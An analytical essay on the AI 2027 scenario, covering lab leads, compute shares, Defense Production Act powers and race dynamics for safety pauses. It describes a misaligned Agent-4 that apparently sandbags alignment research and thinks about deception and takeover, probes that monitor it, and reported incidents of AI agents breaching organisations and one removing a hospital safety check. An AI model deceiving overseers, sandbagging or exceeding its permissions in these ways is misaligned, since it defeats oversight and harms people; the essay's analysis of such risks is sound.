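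The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that once AI is better than the best people at every research task, no task remains that only people can do, and the one serious bottleneck left is compute for experiments. He thought that much better research taste could make the same chips more than a hundred times as useful. This answers Newman's general argument, but the size of the compute bottleneck is still a guess. If the bottleneck is severe, the multipliers stay low, a three-month lead is worth less, and chips matter more than a head start.

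Some evidence from existing models suggests that leads tend to shrink. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares each developer's new model with the one it replaces, in separate categories of ability. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind. This could be because a weak model has more room to improve, or because its developer learns from stronger rivals. To distinguish the two, the study estimated the influence of the developer's old model and of the best rival model separately. Once it accounted for the old model, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. The estimated effect was −0.078, with a standard error of 0.116, so it could easily be zero.

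This fits diminishing returns better than copying. But the data come from public leaderboards, can't establish the cause, and cover a period when AI did little of the research.

### DeepCent and the missing Americans

AI 2027 mostly agrees with the simple model. The trailing American companies are still about six months behind in July 2027, within the original range, although OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 1.5 to 10. They may be closer, because the six months are counted from when they release their systems, and they could have better systems internally.

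The lead over China, measured in calendar time, grows in AI 2027. DeepCent is two months behind in August 2027 and three months behind in November. AI 2027 explains that new export controls on chips make the gap more likely to grow. As in the model, the lead grows because the leader has more compute.

Replying to the authors' defence, Gatlen accepted that a few months could create massive differences between two AIs, and that a faster takeoff makes concentrated power more likely. He objected that the scenario applies this reasoning to American companies but not to the Chinese one, DeepCent.

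The theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 is a good explanation for why DeepCent stays close, since it gives the company OpenBrain's best model. From March to July, OpenBrain does 32 months' worth of ordinary research. At half that speed, DeepCent would do 16 months' worth and end up 16 months of ordinary research behind. OpenBrain covers that much in about seven weeks at its June and July speed, so AI 2027's figure of a two-month lead is about right. China has a tenth of the world's AI compute, but pooling its chips makes half speed more plausible.

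AI 2027 attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to its lack of compute. But algorithms account for about half of progress, so the August multipliers of 10 for DeepCent and 25 for OpenBrain would put DeepCent at a little over 40 per cent of OpenBrain's pace even if the two had equal chips. DeepCent's shortage of compute should slow it further, so the scenario's two-month gap may be too small.

Neither theft nor pooling explains why every American company is further behind than DeepCent. An American company that was three months behind in late 2025 would still be three months behind in August 2027, even without stolen weights, if it kept up its research and its supply of chips. Gatlen suggested that OpenBrain could be the clear American winner if the government consolidated research, or if profits, fame or capabilities compounded fast enough. In the simple model, compounding capabilities are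 not enough, because the follower's capabilities compound in the same way a few months later. Profits could be enough if OpenBrain spent them on chips that its rivals couldn't get.

The calendar lead also explains why DeepCent worries the company's managers more than OpenBrain's American rivals do. At the end of September, a company two months behind is 75 months of ordinary research behind, and a company six months behind is 103 months of such research behind. Those research gaps are not very different, but if OpenBrain stopped, the first company would catch up about four months before the second. The nearest follower limits how long OpenBrain can pause, and AI 2027 makes that follower Chinese. If an American company had been one month behind, the debate about Agent-4 would have been about that company too.

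### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

Economists have tried to estimate whether the condition for an explosion holds. The same condition determines whether the leader's advantage in efficiency would grow.

Cunningham and colleagues call the condition "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities: how much software progress a company gets from more research effort, how much research effort rises with better AI, and how much AI improves with better software. Progress speeds up by itself if the product is greater than 1. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, research alone has fallen well short of that threshold because new ideas get harder to find.

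They calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on Epoch's capability index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that such an acceleration is probably not happening yet, but they find that the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out an acceleration in the near future.

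OpenAI's typical lead at release was about 3 points. If each point raises research productivity by 9 per cent, that lead would make OpenAI's research about 30 per cent more productive than its nearest rival's. The leader needs an advantage of about 52 per cent, equivalent to the threshold of 15 per cent a point, to offset the harder problems it faces. With equal staff and chips, the follower would therefore improve slightly faster than the leader at present, and the gap would narrow even without copying. If the return rose above 15 per cent a point, the leader would pull away.

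Cunningham and colleagues describe the uncertainty in the data and model behind this calculation as vast. They found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for research, and no good estimate of whether more AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. They also distinguish broad capabilities from the narrow ones needed to improve algorithms. A company could extend its lead in algorithm research without improving as much at the other things Agent-4 does in AI 2027, such as persuasion or running a business.

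A later paper, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is more favourable to AI 2027. It divides AI progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like having more automated researchers. Tadepalli's best estimates meet the conditions for a software-driven explosion on both measures, at 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). If the threshold is 1, as in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, the efficiency estimate barely passes, and both intervals include values well below the threshold.

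*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also says that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion is possible. It explains that software would come first because a company can put an improved AI back to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years to design and build. A company that leads in software therefore doesn't have to wait for suppliers, or for customers to adopt its model.

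Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that a software explosion would probably concentrate power within one country or company because of this speed. They expect a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI also improves and manufactures chips, to spread power across many countries and industries. Their argument about what kind of organisation benefits is reasonable, but several companies could go through a software explosion a few weeks apart. Its effect on power would then depend on what the earliest company did during those weeks. Davidson and colleagues add that a full-stack explosion could still happen if a software explosion never starts or soon levels off. That would give companies with close ties to chipmakers an advantage whether or not they led in software.

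Lifland now expects a slower takeoff than the one in AI 2027. His median estimate of the time from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, compared with nine months in the scenario, and his 80th percentile is about ten years. If the same progress took two years, it would be well under half as fast on average, and each month of lead would amount to proportionately less progress.

### What the companies report

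The leading companies say AI is already doing some of their research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figure also doesn't measure speed, so a project that Claude leads could take as long as one that a person leads.

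Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is consistent with AI 2027's timetable if that pace includes progress from more compute. With algorithms responsible for half of progress, the total doubles only when the multiplier on algorithmic progress reaches 3, which OpenBrain does not achieve until January 2027.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. A person had to step in on more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. So neither company claims to have anything like Agent-3, which does nearly all of OpenBrain's coding by itself.

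If AI help were already widening the gap between companies, the leader should have pulled further ahead during 2026. Instead, the top companies' scores on public indexes were closer in November than in spring. This is weaker evidence against AI 2027 than it looks, because at a multiplier of 1.5, a three-month lead equals only 4.5 months of ordinary research, and that difference is easy to miss in scores that are uncertain by 2 or 3 points. The simple model predicts almost no visible separation until the multipliers are much higher.

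The reports suggest that two companies are at a similar stage of automation at about the same time. If one of them began an intelligence explosion, the other could be only weeks from starting its own. Anthropic's lead of roughly six weeks over OpenAI in November's scores would equal about nine weeks of ordinary research at a multiplier of 1.5. At the multiplier AI 2027 gives for the end of September 2027, the same lead would equal about five years, though Lifland's correction means that those five years would yield less progress than five years of research does today.

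## Who holds the computing power, and whether the leader could take over the rest

A company with more chips than its rivals can lengthen its lead. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's AI compute in August 2027, China has 10 per cent, and the other American companies together have 50 per cent. The White House considers giving OpenBrain most of the other American companies' share.

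### What a company does with its chips

More compute lets a company train larger models, run more experiments and put more copies of its AI to work as researchers. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 per cent for experiments. A rival with the same model but half the chips, divided in the same way, would have half as many AI researchers and half the compute to test their ideas.

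Companies also need chips to serve customers. In *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, Romeo Dean gave what he called a best guess of how the leading company would divide its compute. He expected the share for customers to fall from 33 per cent in 2024 to 13 per cent by the end of 2027, and the share for experiments to rise from 4 to 35 per cent.

Dean expected serving customers to take up 30 per cent of chips in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute that year to run models for users. A company's total compute can therefore be a poor guide to how fast it does research. By the same estimates, Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, so it would have matched OpenAI's research compute if it had used 73 per cent of its chips for research.

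### The forecast behind the scenario

Dean counted compute in "H100 equivalents". The H100 is the Nvidia chip that most AI companies used in 2024, and a newer chip that does twice as many calculations per second counts as two. Chipmakers need silicon wafers, machinery for joining processors to memory, and specialized fast memory. Dean thought the last two would limit production growth to 1.65 times a year. He also expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year, so he projected that the world's stock would grow about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

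He then divided the world's compute among companies, using their announced spending and reports of who rents from whom. He assumed for illustration that OpenAI would lead in 2027, and projected that it would have 20 per cent of the total by the end of that year. Google's AI developers would have 16 per cent, xAI 12, Anthropic 11 and Meta 6. China's AGI projects would have 12 per cent.

By these figures, the race is much closer than in the scenario. Google has four fifths of the leader's compute, and the four American rivals together have more than twice as much as the leader. Dean estimated that Google's AI developers already had slightly more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2024, with 6 per cent of the world's total against OpenAI's 5.

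### Five companies at the end of 2025

Companies rarely publish how many chips they use. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI estimates a company's computing power from the electricity its data centres can draw, its spending and press reports. It runs these uncertain numbers through a simulation many times and reports the middle result and the range that contains 90 per cent of the results.

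Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents of working AI compute at the end of 2025, assuming new chips take three months to install. The table uses that total to convert each company's estimate into a share, and shows the shares beside Dean's forecast.

| Company | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | Share of the world's working AI compute | Dean's forecast share, December 2027 |
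|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 11% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 12% |

Dean's forecast of the world's total compute has held up well. He expected 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million, though not all of them had been installed. He also expected OpenAI to have about 9 per cent of the world's compute in that period, which seems to have been slightly too low.

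OpenAI's estimated advantage over Google in computing power is about 10 per cent, well within the uncertainty, so Google may have been ahead. If a company needs four times the computing power to double its research speed, 10 per cent more makes it only about 5 per cent faster.

The national figures in AI 2027 are plausible too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems up to early 2025, puts about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States. AI 2027 gives American companies 70 per cent.

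Chip ownership is less like the scenario. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, but it rents much of this to others and uses some for older products, such as recommendation systems. If Google had given all its working chips to DeepMind, DeepMind would have had more than twice as much compute as OpenAI. Google's managers could therefore decide to bring the company close to OpenBrain's position, though it would lose most of its cloud business.

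### Power, spending and revenue in 2026

AI 2027 gives OpenBrain 6 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, measured by the electricity it needs. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4, according to Epoch AI. Some outside forecasters expected each company to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. On these forecasts, two companies would each have roughly the capacity that AI 2027 gives to OpenBrain. OpenAI also planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the $40 billion in compute costs that AI 2027 gives OpenBrain for that year.

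Their revenues suggest the same. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue for 2026, while Dean's supplement gives it $45 billion. Companies usually report annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Reuters, citing one source, reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September.

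In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland said that the leading companies' revenue had overtaken AI 2027's forecast. Kokotajlo considered this important because revenue reflects what AI can do in the real world. The revenue is good evidence for the scenario's pace, but two companies are at OpenBrain's level, which is evidence against the assumption of a single leader.

Google and Meta can pay for chips without selling AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025 and Meta more than $200 billion, mostly from advertising. Either could fund a trailing AI lab for years.

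OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI has calculated that if they start with 20 per cent of the world's compute between them and grow by a third more each year than the world does, their combined share would double in about two and a half years. If they divided it equally, each would have 20 per cent, the same share as OpenBrain, by the middle of 2028, less than a year later than OpenBrain does in the scenario. After five years they would have about 80 per cent between them. They couldn't go on growing faster than the supply of chips for long after that, except by taking compute from each other.

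### Whether a close race was foreseeable

Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI was ahead in the early days mostly because it had a head start in using far more compute than other companies. He thought the AI Futures Project could have predicted a close race if it had guessed that compute would not be very concentrated.

Dean's forecast had already predicted that Google would nearly match the leader in compute. Lifland said that the team did much of its compute work early in the project and carried the results over into the scenario. The team therefore had this estimate and published it alongside a story in which no American company came close to OpenBrain. The two are consistent, because a company can lead with only slightly more compute than its rivals, but the estimate makes compute a weak explanation for OpenBrain's lead over Google.

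The record since then suggests that compute does more to get a company near the front than to determine its rank there. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the most compute at the end of 2025, and their models held the top three places on Epoch's capability index in September 2026. But Anthropic ranked first on the index despite being third in compute. In both 2024 and 2025, it spent a little over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing.

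xAI is a stronger counterexample. In March 2025 its Colossus data centre, with 200,000 chips and hardware worth $7 billion, was the world's most powerful AI supercomputer. xAI still took more than six months to pass each of OpenAI's main models that year. Meta had about as much compute as Anthropic, allowing for the uncertainty, and its best model was more than 7 points behind Anthropic's on the index.

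These comparisons come from years when people did most of the research. Chips should matter more once AI does the research, because a company could then use them to run more AI researchers. Even so, OpenAI's slight advantage in computing power at the end of 2025 would not have given it OpenBrain's lead.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The White House would use the Defense Production Act to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent by taking data centres that hold three fifths of the other American companies' compute.

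Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Its first title lets the President require a company to accept an order he considers necessary for national defence and fill it before its other orders. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for that purpose. The Act defines facilities broadly enough to cover most buildings except farms, churches and homes, so a data centre probably counts. It also protects companies from lawsuits over other contracts they break to comply.

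The government routinely uses its power under the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. The Pentagon gives priority to hundreds of thousands of orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. In 2001 the government used the Act to make gas companies keep supplying a nearly bankrupt Californian utility, and in 2020 President Trump used it to make General Motors build ventilators. The government has used its power to allocate goods much less since the Korean War, when officials rationed steel, copper and aluminium among manufacturers. During the pandemic it used that power to keep masks and gloves in the country. It did not hand one company's factories to a competitor in any of these cases.

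The second title of the original Act allowed the President to requisition equipment and materials for defence, with compensation, but Congress let that title lapse in 1953. A President who wanted to transfer ownership of data centres would therefore have to argue that "allocate" includes taking them permanently, or ask Congress for a new law.

The nearest precedent is Harry Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. His lawyers did not rely on the requisition power, which they considered too slow, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to seize the mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Giving OpenBrain its competitors' data centres would go further than Truman did, since he left the companies' own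 managers in charge of the mills.

A seizure would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Dean's supplement puts the world's stock at 60 to 80 million H100 equivalents in the second half of 2027, and the price of a new one at about $15,000. Replacing 30 per cent of that stock would cost about $270 billion to $360 billion. Dean expects the leading company to earn $140 billion in all of 2027, so OpenBrain would need loans or public money to pay for the forced sale in the slowdown ending.

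The government might achieve much of this without a seizure by using its power to put orders first. The Pentagon could place a priority order with OpenBrain for an AI system. Under the rules for such orders, OpenBrain would pass the priority on to its suppliers, including the cloud companies that rent it chips. If the cloud companies were short of chips, they would have to serve OpenBrain before its rivals. If that meant breaking their contracts with Anthropic, for example, the Act would protect them from Anthropic's legal claims.

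This would work best against companies that rent. Google, Meta and xAI own most of the chips they use, so the government would need its less tested power to allocate, whose limits courts have seldom had to decide. The companies with the most money and lawyers would also be the hardest to compel. AI 2027 acknowledges the legal difficulty, but it treats all the trailing companies as if they had data centres to take.

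### Who could stop it

Gatlen argued that politics would prevent the transfer before any court had to rule on it. He thought Google, Meta and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had so much political weight that the government would not risk angering them by favouring one company through nationalisation or by combining their staff and compute into a single organisation.

In AI 2027, the technology industry does have this kind of influence. When a cabinet member suggests nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, the President's advisers, who are industry leaders, persuade him that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". But AI 2027 never explains why, by July, OpenBrain has more influence over the President than rival companies that together have far more compute.

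Gatlen's argument is strongest in normal politics. The White House in AI 2027 would use its plan only if China threatened America's lead, and a President who thought the country was about to lose a war might accept a quarrel with Google. But Truman also thought he was facing an emergency when he seized the steel mills, and the steel companies still won in court.

A LessWrong commenter who defended the scenario suggested that the rivals could instead use their influence to press for one project that included both them and OpenBrain, so that each company could check the others' work. This would be better for a trailing company than a forced sale, and legally easier, because the Defense Production Act lets the President arrange voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this part of the Act in 2020 to coordinate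 the supply of medical equipment.

But the leader would have to share control of its best model, and it would agree only if the others had something it needed. In Dean's forecast they do, since the four American rivals have 45 per cent of the world's compute. The owners would also have to work together, and one of them, Musk, took OpenAI to court. Transformer's newsletter article *Government control of AI has begun* reported the start of the trial in the spring of 2026.

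One company could come to dominate without a seizure or a merger. Lifland told AXRP that even if several companies had nearly equal AI, the government might favour one. If it used that company's AI all the time and did what its chief executive wanted, the company could "probably just crush their competitors". The government could show favour through contracts, permits for power stations, or rules that happen to suit the company. A small technical lead would then matter less than influence with the President.

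### The government and the labs in 2026

The American government has so far signed deals with several AI companies. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that by 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each signed a deal with the Defense Department. Google signed one in the spring of 2026, which angered some of its employees, according to Transformer.

Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon are the best test of Lifland's idea. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave the company a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. ExoBrain's *weekly AI news* (2026) reported that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might label it a "supply chain risk" or compel it under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused, and the government applied the label and told its agencies to stop using Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in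 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of the government's action.

Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the same quarter, and in April it signed large new contracts for compute with Amazon and Google, which suggests that official favour can't easily decide the race. By spring the White House was worried about getting enough of Anthropic's AI. Transformer reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, partly because it worried that the company lacked the compute to serve both them and the government.

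The dispute also exposed Anthropic's dependence on chips rented from companies that have large contracts with the Pentagon. If the government had made those companies choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Anthropic could have lost its compute before a court acted. An administration that threatens to use the Defense Production Act over a contract might also use it in a crisis, although in this dispute it wanted access to a model and wasn't trying to help a competitor.

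Later proposals covered several companies. Senior officials discussed buying government stakes in the major AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of giving the government some of OpenAI's shares. On 29 September, the President signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and each company keeps its own chips.

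Overall, events in 2026 support Gatlen more than AI 2027. The government quarrelled with one leading company and moved closer to another, but it wanted the products of both and had no lasting favourite. But nobody tried to transfer data centres, so nobody has tested whether Google, Meta and Musk could prevent it.

### Mergers and rented data centres

A leader could also try to buy its rivals. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and OpenAI's board refused. Antitrust law forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, so a merger between two of the top three companies would probably face a legal challenge even if both wanted it.

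In the mergers that have gone through, SpaceX absorbed xAI and then bought Cursor, which gives it customers and a way to sell its models to programmers. The Cursor deal strengthened a company near the back of the leading group, so if it affected the race at all, it made the race more even.

Epoch AI reported that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. This was the most important transfer of compute in 2026. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, roughly half of xAI's total at the end of 2025 and a quarter of Anthropic's. Google has also rented capacity from SpaceX.

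A company that was behind thus handed much of its compute to one of the leaders, as in AI 2027's plan, but for money and without the government. The deal suggests that a leader with high revenue can get some of its rivals' chips, but it would struggle to reach 50 per cent of the world's compute this way. The deal costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. xAI is using part of its new capacity to stay in the race and plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents. Google, which also supplies Anthropic with chips, is unlikely to rent out the ones DeepMind needs. Anthropic would also have to give the chips back when the contract ended, whereas OpenBrain would keep the data centres it received.

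## How a close race affects safety and slowing down

If the leading company can't take over its rivals, it has to decide how careful to be while they keep working. In *AI 2027*, this happens in October 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team has signs that Agent-4 is misaligned but no proof. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment research, as if the noise had disrupted an attempt to do it badly. Probes of the model's internal activity keep picking up thoughts about deception and AI takeover, but they also give false alarms. The team wants OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a safer system. Their opponents reply that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

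### A lead as a time budget

A company that is two months ahead can stop for about two months before its nearest follower catches up. It can also spend the lead more gradually, by switching to a safer system that does research more slowly. Let L be the lead in months. If the leader stops for P months and then works for T months at a fraction q of its normal speed, it stays in front as long as

P + (1 − q) × T < L

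The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* roughly follows this rule. OpenBrain spends October training Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so q is about 0.3. The month of training uses up half of the two-month lead. The other half lasts about six weeks at Safer-1's speed. Under the rule, DeepCent should therefore catch up in mid-December, and in the scenario the two companies are level that month.

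OpenBrain's first aligned model, Safer-2, arrives only in January 2028, after the lead has run out. OpenBrain can still compete because the government has by then given it five times as much compute as DeepCent. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors tried for a while to write a realistic good ending in which two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but had trouble doing so. So even with a single American leader, the scenario leaves barely enough time for it.

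A lead gives a company time to be cautious, but the company may not use it that way. In AI 2027, OpenBrain devotes only 3 per cent of its compute to alignment, although it is months ahead of every American rival.

### Two American companies six weeks behind

Suppose two other American companies are six weeks behind OpenBrain and DeepCent is still two months behind. By the same rule, the American rivals would catch up in the middle of November if OpenBrain switched to Safer-1. They would then have something like Agent-4. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewards success at hard tasks and often can't distinguish honest answers from answers that merely look honest, so a rival that trained its model the same way could easily get the same result. If OpenBrain stopped alone, it would delay such a system by only about six weeks.

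The committee that votes on Agent-4 exists under a contract between OpenBrain and the government, so it has no authority over the other companies. Both American rivals would have to agree to a pause, because either could make it pointless by refusing. Even if both agreed, OpenBrain would gain less than three weeks, because DeepCent would then be the closest company behind it. A longer pause would need China's consent.

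In AI 2027, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a joint pause in December 2027 but don't agree on one. A shutdown of AI chips would be the easiest kind to check, because inspectors could confirm it by visiting data centres. But it would be extremely costly, and each side would suspect the other of hiding chips.

Close American rivals would affect the members of the committee differently. The government's members fear losing to China. If OpenBrain paused, another American company would still be more than two weeks ahead of DeepCent, so a pause would set the country back less than in AI 2027. OpenBrain's managers would lose customers and investors to a domestic competitor, so a pause would hurt them more.

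In the AI Futures Project's close-race scenario, two American rivals are one month behind OpenBrain. The President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 and later makes it sell most of its compute to a rival whose model seems more trustworthy. The government can do this partly because it has another strong American model to use.

The companies would also have to judge whether the others were keeping their promises. A competitor's new release shows how good its model was when the company finished it, often a month or more earlier. A company that secretly kept training for a month after a pause began would therefore look the same from outside as one that had stopped. In AI 2027, rivals learn about Agent-4 from a newspaper. Learning that such a system is possible might encourage them to go faster, while learning that its makers distrust it might make them more careful.

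The slowdown ending avoids the problem of a joint pause by merging the companies. The heads of the other American companies agree to support the takeover of their projects in return for concessions, including a role in OpenBrain's project. Executives from the merged companies then sit on the committee. The AI Futures Project has since recommended a different approach. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that it wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, require more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries.

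### The choice between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

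A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the next one by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. If it cuts its own safety to just below s − Δ, it wins the race and expects about s − Δ. It will stay behind as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which means

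s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that the second team won't undercut, so its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the enmity is 0.5, the same lead gives a safety of 0.6 and a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

The paper assumes that all teams have the same enmity, but its reasoning also works if they differ. Each follower then sets its own limit of Δ/e on the leader's safety, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose capability is proportional to time and DeepCent, two months behind, has an enmity of 1. An American rival six weeks behind would then make OpenBrain less careful only if the rival's enmity were above about 0.7. A closer competitor with low enmity toward OpenBrain may therefore be less dangerous than a more distant one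 with high enmity.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to that team than letting another team win. The cut also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

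Armstrong and colleagues compare two teams with five, at enmities of 1 and 0.5. If μ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge generally increase the danger in this model. Knowledge adds danger because a team that knows a competitor is close has a reason to cut corners. But when teams know only their own capability and precautions matter little to who wins, adding teams can make the race slightly safer. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With μ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster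 falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

These percentages are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on three assumptions. First, the model assumes that the first powerful AI decides the whole outcome. If a company that finishes a month later can still compete, winning is worth less, and teams have less reason to cut corners on safety. Second, it assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but a company whose agents break out of tests may lose more time to the consequences than it saved. Third, it assumes that each team chooses its level of safety alone and that no team can make a binding promise. The paper suggests that teams could agree to be safer than they would be on their own, and that merging teams would usually help.

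A fourth assumption, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, makes the model too optimistic. A trailing company could cause one too, so more companies would mean more chances of a disaster.

### What outsiders and competitors can see

Competition may also make dangerous AI more visible. Lifland told AXRP that a closer race would probably shrink the gap between what a company's AI can do internally and what the public can see. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March and the public gets Agent-3-mini in July. If two rivals had been six weeks behind, they could have been selling something like Agent-3 by about the end of April, which would have given OpenBrain a strong reason to release its model earlier.

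In his close-race scenario for the AI Futures Project, Steven Veld similarly argues that companies put powerful agents on the market sooner because they need revenue and investment to keep building data centres. In his story, one of these agents removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, and four patients die. Congress then requires companies to give their models' weights to the Department of Energy for testing. A reader commented that the public would forget four deaths within days, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 to change policy.

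Once AI does the research, a company's unreleased model can be far more advanced than its public one even if competition shortens the time between them. At OpenBrain's multiplier of 50, a one-month lead equals more than four years of ordinary research. Competition therefore makes AI more visible mainly before the intelligence explosion is well under way.

Events in 2026 give Lifland some support, since Anthropic and OpenAI apparently held back Mythos Preview and Astra for only weeks or a few months.

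There is less evidence that companies expose each other's failures. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests. Such tests would have missed Agent-4 in AI 2027, which OpenBrain hadn't released. No competitor uncovered either of two later incidents. In July 2026, Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack on it by OpenAI's agents. Ten days after OpenAI traced that attack to its own systems, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

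Companies have copied each other's safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have done the same, and note that California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks in their laws. A company's published safety rules can therefore raise the standard for its competitors, but they can also lower it.

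### Anthropic's lead condition

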